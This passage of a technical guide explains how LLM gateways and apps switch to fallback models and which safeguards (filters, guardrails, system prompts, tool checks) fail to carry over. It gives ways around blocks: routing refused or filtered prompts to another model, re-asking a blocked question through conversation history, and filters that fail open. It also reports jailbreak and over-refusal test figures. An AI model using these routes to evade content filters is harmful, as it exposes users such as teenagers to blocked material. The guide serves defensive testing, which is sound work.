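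Providers report blocks in several ways, which makes the fault easy to miss. LiteLLM lists content-policy violations under status 400, but Microsoft's *LLM content safety policy* describes a filter that returns 403, a code that usually means the caller lacks permission. Anthropic returns a normal response with a label for the refusal. In *Content policy bug*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, one developer complained that a blocked Gemini prompt produced no answer. Software that treats a 403 as an access problem, or an empty answer as a crash, will handle a block like an outage.

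LiteLLM identifies some blocks by looking for phrases such as "content_filter_policy" in the provider's error message. If a provider reworded its messages, the gateway could mistake a block for a general error. Blocked prompts might then go to the general list, even if the operator had set up the content-policy list carefully.

The default fallback list can also apply when a model blocks a prompt because of its content. LiteLLM originally added the list to handle misconfigured models, then extended it to content-policy violations in November 2024 (LiteLLM, 2024). The automated test for this change passes when the default model answers a prompt that the first model blocked.

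A copy of a later release, hosted by GeneNetwork, shows the order in which the gateway looks for a backup. If the operator has set no content-policy list, the gateway sends a blocked request to the backups listed for that model in the general list, or to the default list if the model has no entry. If a content-policy list exists but does not mention the model, the gateway returns the error without trying a backup. Adding a content-policy fallback for one model therefore stops the gateway from forwarding blocked requests for any model not on that list.

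The current release of LiteLLM may behave differently. The old code applied the same rule to over-long conversations, but LiteLLM has since changed it, so a general fallback can now happen even if the context-length list has no entry for the model. The documentation doesn't specify the order of fallbacks for content blocks. The only reliable check is to send the installed version a prompt that the provider is known to block, outside the live product, and see which model answers.

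Setting the number of retries for content violations to zero may not prevent a fallback. Infosys recommends this setting under a heading about controlling which errors trigger fallbacks, but in the copied code it only stops the gateway from repeating the request within the same group, and the fallback still follows. Infosys's recommended production setup could therefore still send a prompt blocked at GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

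Some developers deliberately send refused requests to other models. *When the LLM Refuses*, by sm1ck, describes a companion-chat product that does this. LiteLLM accepts custom rules that mark an answer as failed based on its wording, so even a trained refusal can trigger a switch. A team that inherits a product should look for such rules, since a previous developer may have added them to reduce complaints about unnecessary refusals.

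### One configuration, four failures

Suppose the pharmacy uses the following settings, which resemble the examples in Infosys's guide. Each name stands for a model from a different company.

```yaml
litellm_settings:
  num_retries: 2
  request_timeout: 10
  fallbacks: [{"assistant-large": ["assistant-small"]}]
  default_fallbacks: ["assistant-spare"]
```

The pharmacy has set no list for over-long conversations or blocked prompts. What follows assumes that the gateway works like the release GeneNetwork copied.

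**A timeout can trigger the switch.** If the large model does not reply within 10 seconds, the gateway tries it twice more. If both retries also time out, the gateway sends the request to the small model, so the customer waits at least 30 seconds. Without the timeout line, LiteLLM's limit would be 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. OpenAI's Python library times out after 600 seconds by default, so an app using it would stop waiting long before the gateway switched models, and the app's own error handling would determine what happened next.

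When the product exceeds a **rate limit**, the provider returns error 429, and the small model answers after two failed retries. If the errors continue, the gateway temporarily stops using the large model. In LiteLLM's sample settings, this pause starts after more than three failures and lasts 30 seconds. At busy times, the pharmacy's customers could switch back and forth between the two models, even within one conversation. Such switches need not be rare, since Infosys gives an example in which a cheaper fallback handled 10 percent of traffic, though it does not explain how it measured this.

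A conversation that grows too long for the large model can move to the small one without any outage. There is no context-length fallback list, so the gateway uses the general list and sends the request to the small model, which answers if it accepts longer conversations. The next turn will be longer still, so the small model will handle the rest of the conversation unless the app shortens the history.

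If the small model accepts less text, it fails as well, and it is unclear whether the gateway then tries the small model's own backup. According to LiteLLM's documentation for a forthcoming release, it does not, because the gateway stops once it has tried every backup listed for the original model. But Infosys warns about loops between two models that back each other up, which can happen only if the gateway also looks up the fallback model's backups.

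If the provider blocks a prompt and reports the block as an error, the gateway sends the prompt to the small model. If the provider instead returns a normal response labeled "content_filter", the gateway converts it into an error because the pharmacy has a default list. The gateway then looks for a backup, finds the large model's own entry first, and sends the prompt to the small model in this case too. Without the default list, it would have returned the blocked response to the app.

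The default list has therefore opened a path to a model that is not on it. Someone reading the configuration line by line would probably conclude that the last line affected only the spare model. If the large model had declined in ordinary words, with no filter involved, the customer would have seen the refusal, because the gateway would have had no error to act on.

### Paths outside the gateway

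Application code can switch models before the gateway does, or after the gateway's own attempts fail. The search should cover every call to a model in the code and whatever handles errors from that call. Model names may also be in environment variables or in the remote settings that turn features on and off. If the app has a short time limit, it can switch to its own backup while the gateway is still waiting for the primary model.

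Teams need to check provider-side switching separately for each provider. Anthropic's server-side fallback switches models only for safety reasons, and only to a backup that Anthropic permits for the original model. OpenRouter accepts a "fallbacks" parameter in the same format but handles the switch itself, and it also switches for rate limits and downtime. A team that moved from Anthropic's API to OpenRouter could therefore start switching models during outages without editing that parameter. For changes that a provider makes behind a fixed model name, the team can only ask the provider and record the answer.

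Spending limits can change the model on a schedule. LiteLLM's *Budget Fallbacks* describes a setting that is attached to an access key and does not appear in the configuration file. In one example, a key uses GPT-6.1 Sol until it has spent $5 that day, then Claude Sonnet 5 until it has spent $2, and then GPT-6 Luna. LiteLLM describes the gateway as "silently" rerouting the request. A busy product with this setting could use its best model every morning and its cheapest every evening, so a morning test would miss the switch. The gateway makes this change while it checks the key, before its ordinary fallback code runs, so a count of ordinary fallbacks may not include it.

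A rate limit can also come from the gateway itself. According to LiteLLM's *Error Reference*, the gateway adds a "retry-after" header to 429 errors caused by its own limits and does not forward the provider's header, so the operator can tell which limit was hit. Recording the correct trigger matters because the operator can raise the gateway's limit but not the provider's.

Some mobile apps may include a small model that runs on the phone when there is no connection, even if the provider is working normally. The server receives no request, so its logs cannot show that a different model answered. The app's developers will know about this path, but the people who run the gateway may not.

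Buttons and background tasks are easy to overlook because a user thinks of them as part of the same assistant. The button that regenerates an answer may call different code from the one that sends a message, and that code may use a different model. A retry button that appears after an error is especially important to check, because people press it during outages. Sub-agents, which are separate model calls that do part of a larger task, can have their own model settings, as can the code that summarises a long conversation. Trying every button and task while checking the name of the model that responds is slow, but it finds paths that a search of the code can miss.

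The search should include any content filter that is itself a model. In the code that GeneNetwork copied, moderation calls bypass the functions that handle retries and fallbacks. A product that sent both its assistant and its filter through this gateway could therefore have a backup for the assistant but none for the filter.

### A blank inventory

The table should have one row for each model a path can lead to, so a path with several backups needs several rows. Each row should give the exact model and host, not the gateway's label. The column on content blocks should record the result of a test, or "unknown" until someone has run one. The version matters because an upgrade can change what triggers a switch even if the settings stay the same.

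| Path | Where it is set | What triggers it | Model and host it leads to | Does a content block trigger it? | Where the switch is recorded | Software version and date checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway: general errors | | | | | | |
| Gateway: over-long conversations | | | | | | |
| Gateway: content-policy errors | | | | | | |
| Gateway: default list | | | | | | |
| Other deployments under the same name | | | | | | |
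| Settings on a key or a single request | | | | | | |
| Application retry code | | | | | | |
| Provider-side switching | | | | | | |
| Usage or spending limit | | | | | | |
| On-device backup | | | | | | |
| Retry button | | | | | | |
| Regenerate button | | | | | | |
| Sub-agents | | | | | | |
| Summaries and other background tasks | | | | | | |
| Filters that are themselves models | | | | | | |

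## Which safeguards do not carry over to the fallback model

As with the pharmacy's assistant, whether a safeguard survives a switch depends mostly on where it runs.

Suppose a company runs a homework app for teenagers. A large model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, answers their questions, and a smaller model takes over when the large one fails. The company forbids graphic violence, sexual content and advice on extreme dieting. Its assistant can alert a school counsellor when a student seems to be in danger.

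### Trained refusals and the system prompt

A team that mistakes the primary model's trained refusals for blocks by a content filter may not realise that switching models could remove those refusals. Yoshioka (2025) asked on Microsoft's support forum about an Azure model that kept declining requests, with the status "incomplete", even with the content filters off. A moderator replied that the refusals probably came from the model itself. If the homework company mistook such refusals for filter blocks, it would expect them to continue as long as the smaller model had the same filter.

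The labels on past responses help to distinguish the filter's blocks from the model's own refusals. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that Azure returns error 400 with the code "content_filter" when it blocks a prompt, and the finish reason "content_filter" when it blocks an answer. A refusal with neither label probably came from the model, so the team can't count on the fallback model to refuse the same request.

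Even a complete copy of the system prompt can leave gaps, because teams tend to write rules about things the primary model got wrong. If the large model never gave teenagers dieting advice, the company may never have written a rule against it, and the smaller model would then have no instruction about diets. Kondratiuk's shortened prompt failed on his backup model for a similar reason, though it lacked structure rather than a safety rule. Teams can look for missing rules by running the primary model without its system prompt and noting which disallowed requests it still refuses.

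### Filters attached to one deployment

On Azure, a customer sends requests to a deployment, a named instance of a model. Each deployment has its own filter configuration, which Microsoft now calls a guardrail, so two deployments of the same model can filter differently.

A deployment without a custom guardrail gets Microsoft's default, which Microsoft says blocks hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm of medium severity or higher in prompts and answers. The homework company might set its primary deployment to block low-severity content too, but forget to do the same for the fallback. Microsoft's definition of low-severity self-harm content includes instructions for drastic and unhealthy weight loss. During an outage, a student could therefore receive crash diet instructions that the primary deployment's filter would have blocked.

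Such a mismatch can easily arise. A script that creates the fallback deployment with Azure's command-line tool can't give it a custom filter. Removing a model from a guardrail in the web portal returns the model to the default guardrail. Each guardrail also belongs to one Azure resource, the account that holds a group of deployments. A backup in a different resource, perhaps in another region, needs its own copy of the guardrail, and someone may later edit only one of the copies.

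Microsoft applies its guardrail system only to models that Azure sells directly, so a fallback model from another seller may fall outside it. For models from its wider catalogue, Microsoft describes a separate default filter in the documentation for its older portal.

An app can avoid depending on the deployment's guardrail by naming one in each request. The named guardrail overrides the deployment's, and Azure returns an error if it doesn't exist. However, Microsoft uses the default guardrail for requests that include an image. A homework app probably receives many photos of worksheets, so this exception could affect a large share of its traffic.

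Microsoft also lets administrators set minimum controls for every deployment in a subscription or resource group. A fallback deployment that lacks them then counts as non-compliant, which should make it easier to find.

Azure also offers agents, which combine a model with instructions and tools. An agent with its own guardrail should keep it when the underlying model changes, because the agent's guardrail fully overrides the model's. An agent without one inherits the guardrail of its model deployment, so switching the agent to another deployment can change its filter too.

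Correct settings do not prove that a filter runs. Klymok (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, reported that a custom filter on a GPT-4.1 deployment never triggered when an agent used the deployment, even in tests of every harm category. A moderator for Microsoft replied that the filter worked in direct tests of the model but not through the agent, and that other users had reported similar problems. The case dates from December 2025 and concerns an older version of Azure's agents, so Microsoft may have fixed it since. It is still a good reason to test the filter by sending messages the same way a student would, with the fallback model answering.

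Filters in a gateway can also fail to cover the fallback model. For example, agentgateway puts filter settings inside a model's entry in the configuration file. WSO2's gateway lets an operator add a filter to one provider or to a proxy. A filter on the primary provider would not check what the gateway sends to the fallback provider, but a filter on a proxy in front of both should check what is sent to either.

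### When the filter does not run

Azure's own filter fails open, meaning that a request completes without filtering if the filter is down or cannot finish in time. Microsoft documented this behavior in *Content filtering* in October 2024 and again in its newer overview in April 2026.

An unfiltered response looks like a success, with status 200, an ordinary finish reason and the model's full text. The only sign that filtering failed is an error among the filter results, with the code "content_filter_error" and the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this error. The 2024 example has it in an object called "content_filter_result", but the newer example uses "content_filter_results". Code copied from the older example might miss the error, so it is safer to check for both names.

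During an outage, the fallback model's answers may be more likely to go unfiltered, because a fault or surge in traffic that slows the primary model could also slow the filter. Microsoft's overview doesn't give the filter's time limit or the number of requests that exceed it, so it is unclear how often this happens. Microsoft says the filter normally adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where it runs.

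The error is only useful if it reaches the app. A gateway that converts every provider's responses into one format might drop the filter results, and then the app couldn't tell that an answer was unfiltered.

### Why the filter needs a separate test for each model

To see how the model and the filter combine, suppose the company tests the homework app with disallowed requests. The large model refuses 98 percent of them, and the output filter catches 90 percent of its answers to the rest. The small model refuses 80 percent, and the filter catches 80 percent of its answers to the rest. These numbers are invented. The harmful-response rate is

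*H* = *a* × *m*,

where *a* is the share of disallowed requests that the model answers and *m* is the share of those answers that the filter misses. For the large model, *H* is 0.02 × 0.10, or 0.2 percent. For the small model it is 0.20 × 0.20, or 4 percent. Without a filter, *m* is 1 and the small model's rate is 20 percent.

| For every 10,000 disallowed requests | Model answers | Filter catches | Answers that reach students | Harmful-response rate |
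|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model with filter | 200 | 180 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Small model with filter | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 | 4% |
| Small model without filter | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 20% |

The switch makes disallowed answers 20 times as common, because the small model answers ten times as many disallowed requests and the filter misses twice as large a share of its answers. If the filter is missing, disallowed answers become 100 times as common. If the company had assumed that the filter would still catch 90 percent, it would have predicted a rate of 2 percent instead of the actual 4 percent.

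The filter can perform worse even if nobody changes it. Suppose every disallowed answer is either a violent story or a starvation diet that looks like an ordinary meal plan. The filter catches 95 percent of the stories and 70 percent of the diets, whichever model wrote them. Of the large model's 200 disallowed answers, 160 are stories and 40 are diets. The filter catches 152 of the stories and 28 of the diets, for a total of 180 answers, or 90 percent.

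The small model is worse at recognising a dangerous diet, so its 2,000 disallowed answers include 800 stories and 1,200 diets. The filter now catches 760 of the stories and 840 of the diets, a total of 1,600 answers, or 80 percent. The filter's overall rate has fallen because the small model produces more of the answers that the filter catches less often. The team therefore has to measure each filter rate separately on the answers that each model lets through.

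A small model's disallowed answers might instead be blunter and easier for the filter to catch. But the filter would have to catch 99 percent of them to bring the small model's rate down to the large model's 0.2 percent.

An input filter is less of a problem because it checks what students write, which is mostly the same whichever model answers. If the filter runs with the same settings before both models, its catch rate should be about the same.

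Teams can also choose a filter threshold that is safe only with the primary model. Microsoft classes historical references to the Holocaust as violence of medium severity, which the default filter blocks. A homework company would have good reason to raise its violence threshold to high so that students could ask about history. But the medium level also includes instructions for attacking a person. If the large model reliably refuses to write those, the company will see no harm from the looser setting in testing. A smaller fallback model that refuses less reliably could write such instructions, and the filter would let them through.

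A monthly average can hide the effect of a fallback. If the small model handles 1 percent of the disallowed requests, the app's overall rate rises only from 0.2 to about 0.24 percent, even though students who use the app during the outage face a rate of 4 percent. If the small model handles about 5 percent, it produces half of the disallowed answers that reach students.

### Age and account settings

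Whether an age setting carries over to the fallback model depends on how the app applies it. If the app adds the student's age to the system prompt, the fallback model receives the age as long as it gets the same prompt. If the app instead sends younger students to a deployment with a stricter filter, the protection depends on which deployment takes over. Suppose the company has one deployment for students under 16, another for older students, and a single backup for both. During an outage, both groups would get the backup's filter, even if the company had chosen it with the older students in mind.

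Azure's guided setup for agents could lead to the same problem. Microsoft asks a developer about the agent's intended users, data and tools, then chooses controls to match. Those controls belong to the agent, so a student who moves to a different agent during an outage gets only the new agent's controls.

If each request named the guardrail, the student would keep the same setting on the backup model, except for images. For this to work, the gateway would have to forward the name, and the backup's resource would need a guardrail with the same name and contents.

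### Conversation history and earlier refusals

An app normally sends the fallback model the whole conversation, including any earlier refusals. But by default, Microsoft's input filter checks only the latest user message for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Suppose the filter blocks a student's question about a crash diet, but the app leaves the question in the conversation. If the student then types "please answer my last question", the new message contains nothing for the filter to block, and the model still receives the old one in the history. The large model might decline to answer it, but if the small model answers, only the output filter can stop the response.

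The app can avoid this by deleting blocked messages from the history or by using a filter that also checks earlier turns. Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* describes a gateway filter that can check either the full chat history or only the user's content.

If the fallback model accepts less text, the app may also cut the oldest turns, including an earlier refusal and the message that prompted it. Some products respond to repeated refusals, for example by showing a helpline after the third. If the code recognises refusals by their wording, it may miss those that the fallback model words differently.

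### Tool permissions

A rule that exists only in the system prompt, such as asking a student before alerting a counsellor, still works after a switch only if the fallback model follows it. A permission check enforced by the tool's own server applies to any model. For example, if the server checks that the student attends the school before it sends the alert, it will still do so after the switch.

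Microsoft can scan what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns, but only for agents that customers build in its agent service. The scans are still in preview and run only if the agent's guardrail includes controls for them. If a product normally uses such an agent but its fallback calls a model deployment directly, the switch removes the scans.

### Small models on the user's device

Some apps fall back to a small model on the user's phone or computer, and the differences between the main and fallback models are especially well documented for this setup. Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, calls it hybrid inference. The app uses one of Google's Gemini models in the cloud and the much smaller Gemini Nano on the device. Firebase's documentation covers features and settings, but not how often the two models refuse the same request.

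According to Firebase's *Configuration options for hybrid experiences in Android apps*, an Android app that prefers the cloud model switches to the fallback model only when the phone is offline. In any other failure the app gets an error, so an outage at Google would not trigger the switch. For web apps in Chrome, Firebase describes the same mode as switching whenever the cloud model is unavailable, and lists quota limits among the problems a hybrid app can overcome. A web app may therefore switch during a provider outage too, and its developers should test whether it does.

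The adjustable safety filters run only in the cloud, so an offline phone cannot use them. Firebase's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes them as server-side classifiers for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, and Gemini Nano is not on the list of models that support them. Google says all Gemini models, which may include Nano, have built-in protections against severe harms, but Firebase does not specify which checks run on the device.

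Firebase suggests that apps with their own moderation turn off automatic blocking and act on the safety ratings that come with each response. If the on-device model's answers have no ratings, code that blocks only answers with a high rating for harm will let all of them through.

Developers also configure the two models separately. The cloud model's settings include a system instruction, safety settings and tools. The device model's settings include none of these, only things like answer length and randomness. Developers should check that the homework app's rules reach the device model.

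Android apps also lose the structure of a conversation. According to Firebase, the software joins the whole chat into one block of text, and the device model cannot distinguish who wrote which part. The model might then treat a student's claim that the teacher had approved a topic like a real instruction from the company. The device model can't use tools either, so the assistant could not alert the counsellor. Firebase recommends using only the cloud model for chat and tools.

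The whole request to the device model must fit within 4,000 tokens, or about 3,000 English words. A developer who shortens a long conversation to fit has to make sure not to cut the company's rules. Google has validated the device model only in English and Korean, so a student who writes in Spanish gets a model not validated for that language.

Correcting a weak instruction can take longer in a hybrid web app. Firebase (2026) offers templates that keep system instructions and safety settings on its servers, where a team can change them without updating the app. Hybrid web apps can't use these templates, even for requests that go to the cloud, so the team has to change the instructions another way or publish a new version of the site.

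The fallback model can also vary between phones, because different devices run different versions of Gemini Nano, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*. A part of Android called AICore chooses the version and keeps it up to date, so the model can change without a new release of the app. Safety test results from one phone may not apply to another, or to the same phone after an update.

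Firebase's monitoring console shows no data for answers generated on the device. On Android, each Firebase response includes a field showing whether it came from the device or the cloud. To learn how often students used the fallback model, the homework company would have to save that field on the phone and upload it once it was back online.

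## Measuring the safety gap between the two models

The homework app's harmful-response rates of 0.2 and 4 percent are invented. In most published tests, a large model and a smaller one from the same family score much closer together than that, and the smaller one sometimes does better. The newest jailbreak tests, however, show a wide gap. None of these tests covers a whole product, so a team still has to measure the gap in its own product.

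### Large and small models on the same tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) compares the flagship model Sol with two smaller ones, Terra and Luna. The models answered difficult test conversations based on real use, without any outside filters. According to OpenAI, the tests cover several languages and include long conversations, and another model grades the answers. A score of 0.95 means 95 percent of the answers broke no rule.

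In August, OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on that update, gives their scores at the lowest reasoning setting in use. The two reports should not be compared, because the tests may have changed between them.

| Category | Sol, July | Luna, July | Sol, August | Luna, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.934 | 0.940 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
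| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.987 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Extremism | 0.962 | 0.981 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
| Hate | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.945 | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Gore | 0.708 | 0.585 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.948 | 0.944 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.922 | 0.966 |

In July, Luna scored slightly higher than Sol in six of the eight categories but much lower on gore. In August, Luna did better than Sol on gore and on both kinds of sexual content. A team that relied on July's results would have been wrong about which model was weaker on gore in August, even though both models had kept their names.

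Some of these differences may be due to chance. All the July gore scores are multiples of 1/65, so that test probably had 65 conversations. If so, Luna failed 27 and Sol failed 19, a difference too small to rule out chance. The extremism scores fit a test of 53 conversations, in which case the models would differ by only one conversation in August.

The gap is wider when someone tries to defeat the model's safety training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model refused. Astra is the flagship of the GPT-6 family, Sol is now the middle model, and Luna is still the cheapest.

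| Subject of the attack | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 | 5.8 |
| Biology, severe | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 | 10.3 |
| Violence, moderate | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 | 21.6 |
| Violence, severe | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 | 59.0 |

On the severe biology attacks, Astra failed 1.8 percent of the time and Luna 27 percent, or 15 times as often. The 95 percent confidence intervals are too far apart for chance to explain the difference. Larger models were not always safer, though, since Luna scored higher than the larger Sol on cybersecurity. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests overall, including legitimate ones.

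OpenAI also ran a refusal evaluation on biology requests. On the most dangerous requests, Astra failed 0.2 percent of the time and Luna 1.5 percent. The previous generation had almost no gap, with Sol failing 5.7 percent of the time and Luna 5.4 percent. Both the small and large models improved, but the large one improved more, so upgrading the primary model can open a gap even if the fallback model also gets safer.

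An older fallback model may be a bigger problem than a small one. GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse than GPT-6 Luna on the jailbreaks, but the comparison is unfair to Sol because OpenAI built that test from prompts designed to defeat earlier models. OpenAI's August tests for users under 18 are more relevant to the homework company. On eating disorders, Sol scored 0.808 and Luna 0.810, while the June version of the older GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.635. OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference between the generations, which suggests this test was small too. A newer model isn't always safer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3 Instant scored lower on average than GPT-5.2 Instant on disallowed content.

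Models of the same generation can also behave differently for reasons other than size. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking declined or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30 percent of the questions on one biology test, compared with 0.1 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. The test measured knowledge, so declining was not necessarily the right response. But a product that switched between these two models would have refused far more requests with one than with the other.

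All these tests leave out the safeguards around the model. OpenAI serves GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI does not mention Luna when it describes these classifiers. A product that fell back from Sol to Luna might lose this protection, and the scores above would not show it.

Refusal tests also miss harm from poor answers to permitted questions. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinicians' questions, the August version of Sol scored 54.0 and Luna 44.1. In July, Luna also scored lower than Sol on avoiding overwriting a user's files (0.73 compared with 0.83). The pharmacy and the makers of a coding agent would need to test for these problems separately.

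### Studies of models from many developers

Independent studies mostly find that a model's size poorly predicts its safety. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models on four sets of prompts and collected more than 7 million responses. It measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts and how often it refused harmless ones.

On one of these sets, three models of nearly the same size differed widely in safety. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers to 29.71 percent of harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B to 0.30 percent and Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.16 percent. Llama refused 11.12 percent of harmless prompts, but Qwen refused only 0.80 percent, so Qwen's safety did not come from refusing everything. Across all 21 models, the rate of unsafe answers and the rate of refusing harmless prompts were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.032).

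Al Hasan and Biswas found that models from the same family tended to behave alike, even across generations and sizes. They attribute this to how each developer trains its models after the initial training on text. The study included too few generations per family for the differences between families to reach statistical significance. Most of its models are also older than those in OpenAI's reports.

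*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also found that the number of parameters had no effect on how often models refused its prompts. Llama 8B was the most likely to refuse completely, while OLMo 7B, which is similar in size, was the most likely to comply. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that models trained on examples containing an explicit statement of refusal wrongly refused more harmless requests than models trained only on the reasons for refusing. The effect was the same in models from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

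A small model can refuse most harmful requests and still cause harm with the answers it gives. *LJ-Bench* (2026) found that a model with 2 billion parameters refused between 62.9 and 92.4 percent of harmful requests, depending on the test conditions, and that the answers it did give could be as specific as those of larger models.

These results suggest that a smaller model from the same family is usually a safer guess than an unfamiliar model the same size as the primary. A backup from another company is more useful when a whole provider fails, but its safety is harder to predict from published scores, so testing the product matters most for that kind of fallback.

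### Choosing the prompts

The test should compare the whole product when the primary model answers with the whole product when the fallback model answers. *RADE*, a conceptual paper (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), argues for evaluating the whole system that decides how to handle a request, since a bad routing decision or an update can make even a good model fail.

The company needs three kinds of prompt. Disallowed prompts are requests for something its rules forbid, such as a starvation diet. Ordinary prompts are typical homework questions. Borderline prompts are questions that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, such as how the Holocaust was carried out or how much a teenage runner should eat before a race.

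Measuring over-refusal requires borderline and ordinary prompts. A fallback model that refused everything would have a harmful-response rate of zero, but students could not use it for history homework. They might also switch to a chatbot with no safeguards for teenagers.

The disallowed prompts should test every rule in the product, including rules that no public test set covers. The pharmacy would need many questions about doses, which an ordinary safety test might class as harmless. Indirect requests matter as much as direct ones, because students rarely say they want to break a rule.

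The source of the prompts can bias the comparison. OpenAI built its difficult sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, which puts those models at a disadvantage against a new one. A product team can easily introduce the opposite bias. Suppose the homework company rewrites its system prompt to fix each past complaint for the large model, then uses those complaints as test prompts. The large model will look better than it is. The company can avoid this by writing new prompts from the rules, or by sampling student messages without looking at the model's answers.

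Real conversations help show how often problems occur in normal use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer from each and had Sol write a new one. It used only conversations from users who had agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A classifier then labelled the new answers, and OpenAI estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 would break its harassment policy. OpenAI first piloted the method with an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

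A small company can't measure violation rates this low with ordinary traffic alone, because even 10,000 replayed conversations would contain only about one violation. It therefore needs a set of disallowed prompts to test what happens when a student asks for something forbidden, and real traffic to measure how often students make such requests.

### Running the test

Each prompt should go through a test copy of the product twice, once with each model answering. The best way to force the fallback is to make the primary model's address return an error in the test copy, because the request then takes the same path as in an outage. Calling the fallback model directly would skip the gateway, so the test would not show if the gateway dropped a system prompt or a filter setting.

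The team should check which model answered each prompt. When testing the primary model, it should turn fallback off, so that a timeout appears as an error instead of a successful answer from the wrong model. It should also turn off any cache of past answers. Testing both models on the same day, with the same filter settings, reduces the chance that an unrelated update will cause a difference in the results.

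For each request, the team should record whether the input filter blocked it, the model refused it, the output filter stopped the answer, or the answer reached the student. The team should also record any case where a filter did not run. The final result alone would not show whether a gap came from weaker refusals or a missing filter.

Each prompt is worth running several times because a model can give different answers to it. But repeated answers to one prompt can't replace answers to different prompts, because a model that gets a question about fasting wrong may get it wrong every time. The sample sizes below therefore refer to the number of different prompts, which should not be small rewordings of each other.

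Long conversations should be tested in three versions: one with the primary model throughout, one with the fallback throughout, and one that switches from the primary to the fallback midway. In the switched version, the fallback continues from answers it did not write. It might treat an earlier answer as permission to go further, or not see an earlier refusal because the app cut the history to fit the model's context window. The test should also switch back, because the primary model then continues from whatever the fallback wrote.

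OpenAI's replay method happens to test the first answer after a switch, because one model wrote the history and another writes the next answer. Testing later turns requires a simulated student who can react to what the model says. OpenAI uses simulated users in its mental health tests and grades every answer in the conversation. In July, on long conversations about self-harm, the smaller models, Terra (0.947) and Luna (0.905), scored better than Sol (0.856). OpenAI does not report a test that switched between these models partway through a conversation.

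The team should test every language the product serves, using prompts written or checked by fluent speakers. Suppose the app serves students in English, Spanish and Arabic, and 90 percent of the test prompts are in English. A serious problem in Arabic would hardly change the overall score. Each language needs enough prompts to be scored separately, and so does any age group with different rules.

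### Checking the judgements

A model can grade most of the answers, but people need to check its accuracy. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, which complied fully or partly 21 percent of the time. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 responses and agreed in every case on whether the model had complied. They then compared GPT-5.5's labels with their own, and 95 of the 100 matched.

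The researchers graded the help each answer gave, regardless of any refusal in the text. An answer can begin with a refusal and still provide what the user requested. Software that searches for phrases such as "I can't assist" would count that answer as a refusal.

Even a judge that is right 95 percent of the time can distort the comparison when harmful answers are rare. Suppose the homework company's judge misses 10 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones. If the true rates of harmful answers are 0.2 percent for the large model and 4 percent for the small one, the measured rates would be about 1.2 and 4.6 percent. The small model would appear about four times as bad as the large one instead of 20 times, because most of the large model's flagged answers would be false alarms.

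To correct this, people can read every flagged answer. In a test of 2,000 disallowed prompts per model, the judge in this example would flag about 115 answers in total, which one or two people could review in a day. The reviewers should not know which model wrote each answer, because they may expect the smaller one to be worse.

People should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, to estimate how many harmful ones it missed. A second judge model can help them choose more answers to review. Al Hasan and Biswas used judges from two model families and found that they largely agreed on over-refusal but often disagreed on whether an answer was harmful. The answers on which the judges disagree are the most useful to review, but reviewers still need the random sample because both judges can make the same mistake.

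### How many prompts are enough

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*,

which is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 prompts without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent. For the homework app, that would be five times the large model's normal rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.2 percent would take about 1,500 prompts without a failure.

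Comparing two models usually takes more prompts than testing one. The number needed depends on the two failure rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂. For a test with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none, the approximate number per model is

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 80 percent chance is called the test's power. The number 7.84 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate.

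| Primary model's rate | Fallback model's rate | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | about 220 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 0.2% | 0.4% | about 11,700 |

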